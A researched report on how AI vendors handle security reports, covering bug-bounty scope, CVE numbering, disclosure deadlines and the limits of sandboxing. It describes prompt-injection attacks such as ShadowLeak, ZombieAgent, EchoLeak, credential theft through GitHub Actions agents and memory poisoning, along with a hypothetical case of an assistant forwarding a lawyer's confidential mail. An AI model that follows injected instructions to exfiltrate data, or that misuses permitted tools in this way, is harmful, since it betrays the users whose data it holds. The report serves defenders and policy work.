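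OpenAI's rules have changed considerably since Piao, Li and Woods finished collecting policies. They classed OpenAI among the companies that sent reports of AI problems to a separate channel that offered no rewards.

### Anthropic leaves prompt injection unnamed

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent researchers to its public bounty. That bounty covers infrastructure and code but not model responses, and leaves unclear whether a prompt injection qualifies.

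Anthropic requires a working demonstration and pays nothing if it cannot reproduce the flaw from the report. It may close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". It pays one reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It treats flaws in a preview or beta feature as less important for a month after the feature's release.

Anthropic may pay $100 for a report if its only response is to warn users in its documentation. This gives the company an option between fixing a flaw and rejecting the report, but the researcher receives very little if Anthropic decides that users should manage the risk themselves.

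Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026 for flaws that it reports to other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, so they do not change how it handles reports about its own products.

### Separate programmes for jailbreaks

None of the four vendors normally pays for jailbreaks through the programmes described above. Google gave three reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks.

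Some vendors pay for certain jailbreaks through separate programmes. Anthropic runs one for "universal" jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the question. OpenAI runs a private bounty on biological risks, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Researchers can also sell jailbreaks to outside programmes. One of these, 0DIN, pays $500 to $1,000 for bypassing the safeguards of listed models from other companies, and $100 for extracting a system prompt. A jailbreak they buy may still be out of scope for the company that made the model.

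### One report sent to four vendors

A hypothetical report shows how much these differences matter. Suppose each vendor offers an assistant that can read a user's email and calendar. A researcher adds a meeting with an invented title to a test account's calendar, then emails the account a prompt injection. When the account's user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant reads the email, looks up the calendar and sends the day's meeting titles to the researcher's server, without the user clicking anything. The invented title appears in the server log in eight of twenty runs.

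Microsoft would probably rate the flaw critical, because the attacker takes another user's data and the victim does nothing unusual. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction even though it depended on an employee's question, so it would probably treat this victim's request for a summary the same way, though a strict reader could call that request interaction. Microsoft's severity table sets no minimum success rate, but a reviewer might decide that eight successes in twenty attempts make the flaw harder to exploit.

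At Google, the report would count as data theft. Gmail and Calendar are flagship products, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025), so the reward could reach $15,000 before bonuses. If the email made the assistant delete a meeting instead, the flaw would be a rogue action worth up to $20,000. The Gemini calendar flaw described earlier had elements of both, because Gemini leaked the victim's meetings by creating a new event. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying its panel will issue the highest possible reward across its abuse and security tables.

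OpenAI could reject the same report because the attack worked in only 40% of 20 runs. That is too few runs to rule out a true success rate above 50%, so another set might reverse the decision even though what the attacker can steal hasn't changed.

Anthropic's verdict is the hardest to predict. Its reviewers could exclude the flaw as a model response problem if they think the model simply obeyed the wrong text. If they conclude that a filter should have stopped the request to an unknown server, the flaw is in Anthropic's code and therefore in scope. The researcher should begin the report with the outbound request and the control that failed to stop it, before describing the injected email.

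The table shows likely verdicts on this report and two variations. These are predictions from the vendors' published rules, since the vendors decide each case themselves.

| Vendor | No click, 8 of 20 runs | No click, 16 of 20 runs | One click, 16 of 20 runs | Highest reward for the no-click flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | Critical | Important | $30,000 |
| Google | Data theft | Data theft | Data theft, unless the click counts as approval | $15,000 before bonuses |
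| OpenAI | Below the threshold | Eligible | Eligible | $7,500 |
| Anthropic | Depends on whether its code failed | Same | Same | None stated in the policy text |

Microsoft gives a flaw a lower rating if the attack requires a click, but a lower success rate may have little effect. OpenAI may reject a report because of a lower success rate, and requiring a click makes no clear difference there. A researcher who finds the same flaw in several products should therefore record whether the attack requires a click and how often it succeeds, even if the first vendor asks for only one of these. A vendor can also pay a bounty without publishing an advisory, so customers may not hear about a flaw even after the vendor accepts the report.

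### Why vendors reject reports, and how researchers reply

Piao, Li and Woods found seven vendors that excluded some AI flaws as expected model behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described certain problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Anthropic reasons similarly about its coding tool, Claude Code. If a user lets the model edit files without asking each time, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. OpenAI also uses this argument when it refuses to count code running inside its sandbox as a flaw.

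Researchers can reply that a vendor should judge the outcome rather than each step. In the calendar example, the assistant is supposed to read email and look up meetings, but nobody expects it to send the meeting details to a stranger. This argument is much weaker when a user has knowingly turned off a protection, because the vendor warned them what to expect. It is somewhat stronger if the warning was vague or an administrator chose the setting for everyone.

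The most common reason for excluding a flaw, used by eight vendors in the study, was that the reporter had not shown its effect on security. This is also the easiest objection to answer, because a reporter can demonstrate a leak between two test accounts. But a vendor that demands evidence of the worst case may be asking for a test that its own rules forbid.

A vendor can also exclude a flaw that it knows to be harmful. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" while explaining why it would not pay for them. Academics and bug hunters kept asking Google to widen the programme. It did not promise to, but said it planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems.

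Five vendors excluded AI flaws that do not occur reliably. Google's staff have said that when they cannot reproduce a flaw, even with a well-written report and a clear video, they sometimes cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred attempts.

Researchers can report a measured success rate and the conditions of each test. With OpenAI's threshold, they at least know in advance how reliable an attack must be. But the threshold would exclude an attack that steals a whole mailbox 40% of the time and accept one that reveals a single meeting title 60% of the time. A vendor could avoid this by accepting lower success rates for attacks with more serious effects.

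Two vendors excluded problems because they could not fix them directly. One of them, OpenAI, argued that model safety problems are not separate faults that an engineer can fix one by one. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security flaws, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature. Google says it should often keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

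Piao, Li and Woods respond that such statements suggest companies are selling products they acknowledge they can never fully fix, or at least not directly. They compare this with the older software industry's habit of releasing a product first and securing it in later versions. They also allow for the more hopeful view that safeguards will improve with attention, and see Anthropic's jailbreak bounty as a bet on that improvement.

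For data theft, the researcher has a more practical reply, which is that the vendor only has to close the channel that leaked the calendar data. Google and OpenAI now accept reports of injections that cause data theft, so they have largely dropped this objection where a specific repair exists. It is still stronger for jailbreaks, because the harmful result is the answer itself and there may be no separate channel to close.

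Four vendors excluded AI problems they considered low risk. GitHub, for instance, said it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Such a decision can be reasonable, but the customers who bear the risk may not know the company accepted it for them.

A vendor may also reject a report because it already knows about the flaw. Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for attacks that get past Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This warning is more helpful than Microsoft's general exclusion because researchers can decide beforehand whether to spend time on such attacks. However, they can't check from outside whether their own finding has the same cause as the flaws Anthropic is fixing.

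Duplicates have become a much larger burden as researchers use AI to find flaws and write reports. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Reviewers have good reason to reject vague reports quickly, but this makes them more likely to miss a real flaw in a badly written one. A researcher can reduce that risk by putting the stolen test data, the account it came from and the success rate in the first few lines.

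## Deadlines, fixes, CVE numbers and publication

A vendor that accepts a report has to decide what to repair, whether the flaw gets a CVE and when the researcher may publish. The vendor of a hosted AI product can make these decisions separately, because customers receive the fix even if the vendor publishes nothing.

### What a vendor can repair

The narrowest fix addresses the wording of the attack. The vendor can filter the reported text, train the model to ignore it or add a warning to the system prompt. Google added a warning after researchers made its Gemini coding agent publish a secret key, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agent kept the same tools, so anyone who finds wording that gets past the warning can still misuse them.

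A vendor can also close the outbound channel. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the tool that Claude uses to read web pages. A hostile site could lead Claude from link to link and learn the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude opened. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links in pages it had fetched. This closed the channel, but the tool can't follow useful links in those pages either.

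Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent a whole group of attacks if the vendor chooses the restrictions well. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, reports that Anthropic blocked a single command in a code-review agent after he had used it to read secret keys, but another common command had the same effect. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs, but this works only if those tools are harmless. Claude Code used to run a short list of commands without asking the user, and Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises a report that some of them could be used to leak data.

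The most thorough fix is to change the design, for example by keeping secret keys out of the environment where the agent reads untrusted text. This protects the keys even against prompt injections nobody has tried, but it takes longer and may remove features that customers bought the product for.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT show how a new variant can follow a fix. In the first, ShadowLeak, a hostile email made the Deep Research agent send data from the victim's Gmail account to the attacker. The security company Radware reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware learned of the fix on 3 September and published its findings on 18 September, 92 days after reporting the flaw (Radware, 2025).

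OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. But the agent could still open addresses that the attacker supplied, and which ones it opened could reveal information. Radware used this gap to revive the attack with "modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. Radware named the new version ZombieAgent and reported it in September 2025, the same month it published ShadowLeak.

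The first fix stopped the reported attack, and the new version of the attack had to leak data one character at a time. But the channel stayed open, because OpenAI had restricted only one way of using it.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI now bars the agent from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions. This is a stronger fix because it limits where the agent can go as well as what it can write in an address. The rule might not cover every version of the attack, since TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists one that began with an uploaded file. TechRadar adds that Radware did not explain how OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

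Radware found that ZombieAgent could also outlast the conversation in which it started by planting rules in the agent's long-term memory, which the agent then followed every time someone used it. Closing an outbound channel does not delete these rules. The user or OpenAI would have to find and remove any already stored, and a user who never hears of the flaw has no reason to look. Customers of a hosted service may therefore need to act even after the vendor fixes the flaw.

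### Who assigns a CVE

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the authority whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign a number. That authority is usually the vendor.

If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a CVE number or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the number. Before publication, a researcher must use the programme's dispute procedure if the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability. If the vendor agrees that it is one but won't assign a number, the researcher can ask an authority of last resort. MITRE, the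 non-profit that runs the CVE Program, fills this role. It also accepts requests from researchers when a vendor with no numbering authority of its own refuses to request a number.

Flaws in hosted services are eligible for CVE numbers. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority may not decide solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. A special tag marks products that exist only as hosted services, and EchoLeak's record has it. In most cases, however, the rules only recommend assigning a number. Authorities "should" publish and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. A vendor that has repaired its own servers can argue that nobody else needs to act, though the flaw may still have been harmful enough to qualify.

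OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but under its policy it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It does assign numbers for software it distributes, including when users have to act to resolve the flaw. The policy does not cover jailbreaks. The word "generally" allows exceptions for server-side flaws. Even if OpenAI has announced in advance that it will refuse a number, the CVE Program's rules still require a Root to consider the flaw once it is public. But a researcher has to know about this route and be willing to pursue it for a flaw that OpenAI may have fixed months earlier.

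The wording of the report can also affect whether a flaw gets a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, so an injection that only gets past a classifier will probably not qualify. The rules make an exception if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw, which may cover a link filter that misses a whole form of link. If a fix is incomplete, the numbering authority may assign a new number or keep using the old one, so ZombieAgent could have counted as a new vulnerability or as the remainder of ShadowLeak.

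A rule added in August 2026 could help researchers who don't want to accept a bounty's secrecy terms. It requires each CVE numbering authority to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign and publish one. A vendor that doesn't offer this gives up its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE.

### What customers lose without a number

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, a vulnerability scanner cannot flag a flaw that has no CVE, and a security team has nothing to track without an advisory. If the product is purely hosted, a scanner would have nothing to check on the customer's machines. A public record would still help a company find out whether an assistant exposed its email last spring, or compare vendors before buying.

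A CVE record published in October 2026 describes a flaw in the software platform GitLab. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause it to run commands attributed to other people. The record lists the affected versions and the three releases that fix the flaw, so an administrator can act on it without understanding prompt injection. It also gives a severity score of 7.3 and credits the GitLab employee who found the flaw.

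The GitLab record also cites CWE-1427. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness, whereas a CVE identifies one flaw in particular products. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 vulnerabilities under it in October 2026, far fewer than the number of known injection flaws. This is partly because an authority can classify an injection under another weakness, such as the command injection it leads to.

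The latest entries in that list concern versioned software that customers can install. They include a set of agent tools from Amazon, which assigned the CVE number itself, and Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CVE numbering authority, assigned Context7's number and published the record in August 2026, more than five months after the flaw became public. An outsider can therefore publish a record when a vendor publishes nothing, although customers may have to wait for it.

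### Three bounties and no advisory

Aonan Guan's case involved products that customers do run themselves, which makes the lack of CVEs harder to explain. GitHub hosts software projects, and its Actions service can run automated jobs when someone proposes a change (a "pull request") or files a bug report (an "issue"). Companies have added AI agents to these jobs. Guan found that text in a pull request could make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands and post the project's secret keys on GitHub. With researchers from Johns Hopkins University, he then showed similar attacks on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

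An attacker needed no server because data could be sent out through GitHub itself. The first two attacks required no action from the victim. In the Copilot attack, someone at the project had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but the page they saw did not show the malicious instructions.

Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the method could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It blocked one command and warned in the documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.

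Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026 may explain why a critical flaw earned only $100. That amount matches the documentation-warning reward in the terms, which also treat flaws in GitHub Actions as less important unless they affect the company's core assets. However, the terms date from six months after the payment, so they don't confirm the reason for it.

Google paid $1,337 and credited five researchers. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built filters to keep these secrets from the agent. This strengthened the report, because it is harder to call a flaw expected behaviour when the product was designed to prevent it. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said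 it was exploring further restrictions.

| Vendor | Bounty | Response to the flaw | What remained, according to Guan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Tool access broader than the job needs |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt | The same tools and the same attack scenario |
| GitHub | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | Secrets within reach of an agent that reads strangers' text |

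None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered questions from Lyons's newspaper, The Register. Their replies are known from Guan's correspondence and Anthropic's documentation. Guan said he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. Projects often pin an Action to one version so that it behaves predictably, and their owners may never see a warning added later to the documentation.

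Anthropic could not have assigned a CVE number itself in 2025, but it could have requested one from MITRE. It became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). The designation covers Anthropic's services as well as its software, so the company can now number a flaw like Guan's directly. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a vulnerability chief at CISA, said that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). She has since joined Anthropic to lead its vulnerability disclosure.

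The vendors can defend leaving these flaws without CVE numbers, because the CVE rules advise against numbering well-documented risks that an authorised user creates by changing a setting. Some projects were exposed only because their owners had done this, since GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that outsiders send from their own copies of the code. But Anthropic added its warning after Guan's report, so earlier users did not have it. Anthropic had also rated the flaw critical, and the rules advise numbering authorities to agree when a vendor determines that its own product has a vulnerability. An advisory could have told project owners which settings and versions put them at risk.

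### Publishing before a fix

Researchers sometimes publish an unfixed flaw because the vendor has stopped responding. OpenAI tries to prevent data theft by checking whether a web address is safe before ChatGPT loads it. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes a way around this check, which trusted a large site that could forward the browser elsewhere. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity and published the advisory with no fix available.

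On 10 December 2024, Tenable asked OpenAI for a contact, sent the full report and received an acknowledgement. It then asked for news six times, the last on 4 March 2025, 84 days after the report. Tenable's timeline lists only one response from OpenAI in that period, which was to add another person to the conversation on 3 January.

OpenAI may have been working on the problem without saying so, but Tenable had no way to know. OpenAI's later CVE policy says it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and to share progress when there is something noteworthy. OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report well within that time, but the commitment to share progress would not have required it to answer any of the six requests.

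A second advisory, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, also appeared without a fix. The flaw it describes let an attacker plant or steal ChatGPT's stored memories through instructions hidden in website comments when a user asked for a summary of the page. Tenable asked for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and received an automatic reply referring it to Bugcrowd. A week later, Tenable was still explaining that it wanted to report a vulnerability.

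The independent researcher Johann Rehberger published unfixed flaws on a larger scale. In August 2025 he released a report nearly every day in a series called "The Month of AI Bugs". The first fifteen reports covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and the coding agent Devin. One described another gap in the address check that Tenable had tested, so OpenAI could not have fixed the check just by ceasing to trust one site.

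Willison wrote that vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but that in an "alarming number of cases" they had not done so within 90 or 120 days. He gives no total. His summaries mark one flaw, in the coding agent Amp, as fixed and list CVEs for two others, in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A CVE does not prove that a fix exists, because authorities are supposed to assign the numbers whether or not there is a fix. The fifteen reports therefore show that long delays were common across the industry, but they don't give a reliable rate.

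Willison thought that most of the unfixed flaws would be hard to close without making the product much less useful. Devin, for instance, had no protection against injected instructions to run commands, and running commands is much of what a coding agent is for. Rehberger wrote in several reports that he was publishing so users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk. That reason is convincing when the vendor has had months to act, because users can at least keep the agent away from secret keys or untrusted pages.

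### Deadlines in written policies

The CVE Program does not set a deadline for publication, so companies and researchers write their own. A fixed deadline may be too short if a model needs retraining, which can take longer than changing a line of code. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the AI security company Mindgard will consider retraining time when a vendor asks for an extension, provided that the vendor protects users in the meantime, for example with a filter.

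Mindgard also accepts filters, firmer system prompts and changes to how a product retrieves data as possible fixes. It judges them by how well they hold up, so a fix that fails when someone rewords the prompt may not be enough to close the case. This is a sensible test for ShadowLeak's first fix, although ZombieAgent needed more than new wording. The policy contradicts itself on the deadline. One passage sets it at 90 days, but another has Mindgard publishing 30 days after the report, so a vendor would have to ask which applies.

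OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software and sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent but reserves the right to publish without it, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. Under a similar rule, Tenable could reasonably have published when it did.

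Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much stricter deadlines. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws in other organisations' software after 30 days and the rest after 45, or earlier if a patch comes out. Until then it uses a 90-day deadline.

| Policy | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
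|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, flaws in others' products | 90 days in one passage, 30 in another | Renewable extensions of up to 30 days if the vendor makes progress |
| Anthropic, flaws in others' software from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | 14 more days if a fix is under way; 7 days in total if attackers are using the flaw |
| OpenAI, flaws in others' software | No fixed limit | Publication without consent in listed cases |
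| Anthropic, flaws in its own products | No fixed limit | Researcher waits for written notice |
| OpenAI, flaws in its own products | No fixed limit | Researcher waits for a fix or sufficient mitigation |

Anthropic therefore sets a deadline for other vendors but not for itself. Its rules support outside researchers' right to publish but don't cover what happens if the written notice never comes. OpenAI is more consistent because it sets no fixed deadline for other vendors or for itself.

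A hosted service arguably needs a shorter delay before publication than shipped software. Anthropic normally waits another 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. That reason doesn't apply when the vendor runs the only copy, because users have nothing to install.

The repair itself can still be slow. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and roughly three months to fix ZombieAgent, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. A 30-day deadline would have expired before any of these fixes. A firm date might have made the vendors work faster, or it might have led researchers to publish working attacks while users were still unprotected. Extending the deadline when the vendor shows visible progress, as Mindgard does, handles this better than a fixed number of days.

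Companies also miss their own deadlines. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws discovered with its AI. VulnCheck counted ten findings in that record that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 that were due to reach it within 30 days. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold some of them back, but vendors have less reason to meet a deadline if they learn that nothing happens when it passes.

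### Should researchers share injections like malware?

Michael Bargury, a security researcher who runs the blog mbgsec, objects to privately reporting every successful injection. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that vendors cannot fix prompt injection and that after they block one prompt, another will work, often on the same day. He says that calling the first prompt "fixed" makes defenders complacent. He thinks an agent is exposed because of how its vendor chose between power and risk, and he wants customers to see vivid examples of what that choice allows.

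Bargury compares injections to malware. Security teams share new malicious programs as soon as possible, usually as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), rather than reporting each one privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would treat individual injections the same way and only disclose flaws in an agent's architecture to vendors, since a vendor may have made a risky choice without realising it.

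The comparison with malware is weakest on what researchers would share. A hash helps defenders recognise a malicious file but doesn't let anyone rebuild it. The text of an injection is the attack itself, and anyone who can send an email can reuse it. A hash of that text would be safe to publish but of little use, because changing one word produces a different hash. Malware authors can alter their files too, but rewording a sentence takes less skill. Customers can install antivirus software, but they usually can't add their own filter in front of a hosted model. They may be able to disconnect a mailbox from the service.

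There is a strong case for delaying publication when the vendor can close a specific channel. If Radware had published ShadowLeak in June 2025, attackers would have had a working method for about seven weeks before the fix. Bargury would probably accept private disclosure in that case, since he agrees that it helps when a vendor can fix the flaw. His distinction is harder to apply to an actual report. An injection that steals data has to send the data somewhere, so publishing the injection's text usually reveals the channel too.

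ZombieAgent partly supports his prediction that new attacks will follow a fix. But Radware needed a new way to use the channel as well as new wording, and its private report gave OpenAI time to restrict that method too.

Bargury's argument is much stronger when no repair is coming. If a vendor regards a weakness as part of the design, or leaves it open for 120 days, continued secrecy mostly prevents customers from limiting what the agent can reach. A researcher can tell customers about the weakness without publishing the text that exploits it. Anthropic's warning to use its review tool only on trusted pull requests is a good example, because project owners learn what to change and attackers gain little. But Anthropic put the warning only in the documentation, and another five months passed before Guan published his account.

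## What a vendor's sandboxing statement does and does not guarantee

Customers of a hosted product can't patch it themselves, so they depend on the vendor's built-in limits. Vendors often summarize those limits by saying that the product, or part of it, runs in a sandbox. "Sandbox" can refer to at least five boundaries, and a product may have some of them without the others. An assistant compromised by prompt injection can leak private data even when all five hold.

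### The boundaries a sandbox can provide

Many vendors use "sandboxed" to mean that code cannot reach the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. They usually enforce this with a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that the operating system separates from everything else on the machine. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that exploits a kernel flaw may get out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, as Docker explains in *Isolation layers*, which describes its sandboxes for coding agents. Code that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, to reach the host. Microsoft's workflow service Azure Logic Apps puts each session of AI-written code behind its own hypervisor boundary, according to InfoQ (2026).

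A sandbox that protects the host may still have internet access. The vendor can remove that access or route every outgoing request through a filter, often a proxy server with an allowlist of approved addresses. The proxy should sit outside the sandbox, because untrusted code may be able to change or avoid a check that runs beside it. InfoQ (2026) describes a Microsoft toolkit that scans an agent's code before running it. A proxy separately blocks any request to an unlisted address, whatever the rules inside the sandbox allow.

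If an allowlist includes a site that forwards requests, data can pass through that site to an attacker, as it did through the Teams service in EchoLeak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs. A vendor can also miss a route altogether. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one such route out of ChatGPT's code environment.

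Whether one tenant can reach another depends partly on what the vendor reuses. A new virtual machine for each session leaves nothing behind for the next customer. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a different arrangement, in which developers who build products on Claude can return to the same container for up to 30 days. Only the developer's workspace can access that container. This separates developers from one another but not the customers a developer serves from one workspace, so the developer has to keep those customers apart.

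Other statements concern which folders are available inside the sandbox. In the government version of Claude's desktop application, sandboxed code can access only the folders the user has attached, some temporary space and read-only reference material, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. The application writes changes straight to the attached folder, so the sandbox protects only files outside it. Claude's own file tools run outside the sandbox and can open other folders if the user approves, unless an administrator has restricted which folders are allowed.

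The fifth boundary separates displayed web content from the page around it. When an assistant writes a small web page and previews it, the product can put the preview in a restricted browser frame. The browser stops the preview's scripts from accessing the main page's cookies and stored data, and the frame's settings determine whether the preview can open new windows. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that ChatGPT used such a frame and asked for the user's approval before a preview contacted outside servers, but Check Point found that popup windows bypassed these restrictions.

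### How an assistant can leak mail while the sandbox holds

A sandbox confines code, but the assistant that decides to run the code usually works outside it. In the government version of Claude, the virtual machine runs only commands and code the model has written. The program that carries out the model's decisions runs in the ordinary desktop application, as do the tools for fetching web pages and using connected services. GitHub (2026) similarly said that its June 2026 release of sandboxes for its coding assistant, Copilot, focused on isolating the shell commands Copilot starts.

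Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, runs its code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that this isolation limits where the code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". It adds that when Claude operates the user's own screen, there is no sandbox between Claude and what the screen shows.

Suppose a lawyer uses an assistant that can search, read and forward her email. It can also run code in a new virtual machine that has no network connection and that the vendor destroys after each session. An outsider sends her an email containing a prompt injection, and she later asks the assistant for a table of the week's invoices.

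The assistant searches the mailbox and reads the attacker's email along with the invoices. It runs code in the virtual machine to build the table. Then, following the injected instructions, it searches for messages about a confidential settlement and calls the forwarding tool with the attacker's address. The mail provider sends the messages, and the lawyer sees the table she asked for.

After the leak, the vendor could inspect its sandbox and truthfully report that every boundary had held. The code never reached the host or the network and opened no files outside its folder, and no web preview touched the main page. No tenant reached another tenant's data, because the lawyer was entitled to read every message that leaked. The mail left through her own account, using a tool that she had authorised and the vendor had built to send mail.

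ShadowLeak worked in much the same way, by making ChatGPT's research agent misuse a permitted tool for opening web pages. Radware's researchers said the core weakness was the agent's ability to use tools, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*.

To protect the lawyer, the vendor has to restrict the forwarding tool. It could remove the tool, allow forwarding only to colleagues, or require her approval for each message. In the government version of Claude, sending or forwarding mail through the Microsoft 365 connector always requires approval, and administrators cannot change this. Approval works as a control only if the approval dialog shows the recipient and the lawyer reads it.

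Cowork lets users choose how many of Claude's actions need their approval. In its least restrictive mode nothing checks Claude's actions, although Claude still has to ask before permanently deleting a file. Anthropic advises approving actions manually when a task involves sending messages. A customer who has heard only that Cowork runs in an isolated environment could easily assume that sending messages has the same protection as deleting files.

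In newer versions of Anthropic's code execution tool, code in the container can call other tools that the developer has supplied. The container still has no internet connection, but if one of those tools sends email, the code may be able to use it to send a message out without making a network request itself.

### OpenAI's statement on Lockdown Mode

A sandboxing statement is easier to test once a reader has identified the component it covers, the boundary, the attacker, the settings under which it holds and the exceptions. OpenAI's statement on Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, includes most of these. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

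OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, so fixed rules turn them off whatever the model decides. In this mode, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of this design because the controls don't depend on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He added that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

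OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December 2026, lists what the setting changes. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and stops users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code. ChatGPT may also not display images in its replies, which matters because image requests can carry data out, as in EchoLeak.

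OpenAI acknowledges several limits to Lockdown Mode. A prompt injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, and a user can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI also says that it "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Check Point's popup attack, which OpenAI has since fixed, was one such technique.

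The rules for apps depend on the account. In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, so administrators choose which remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable an action if an attacker could see its effect. Forwarding mail to any address is such an action. If the lawyer's administrator allowed it anyway, the attack in the example could still succeed with Lockdown Mode on.

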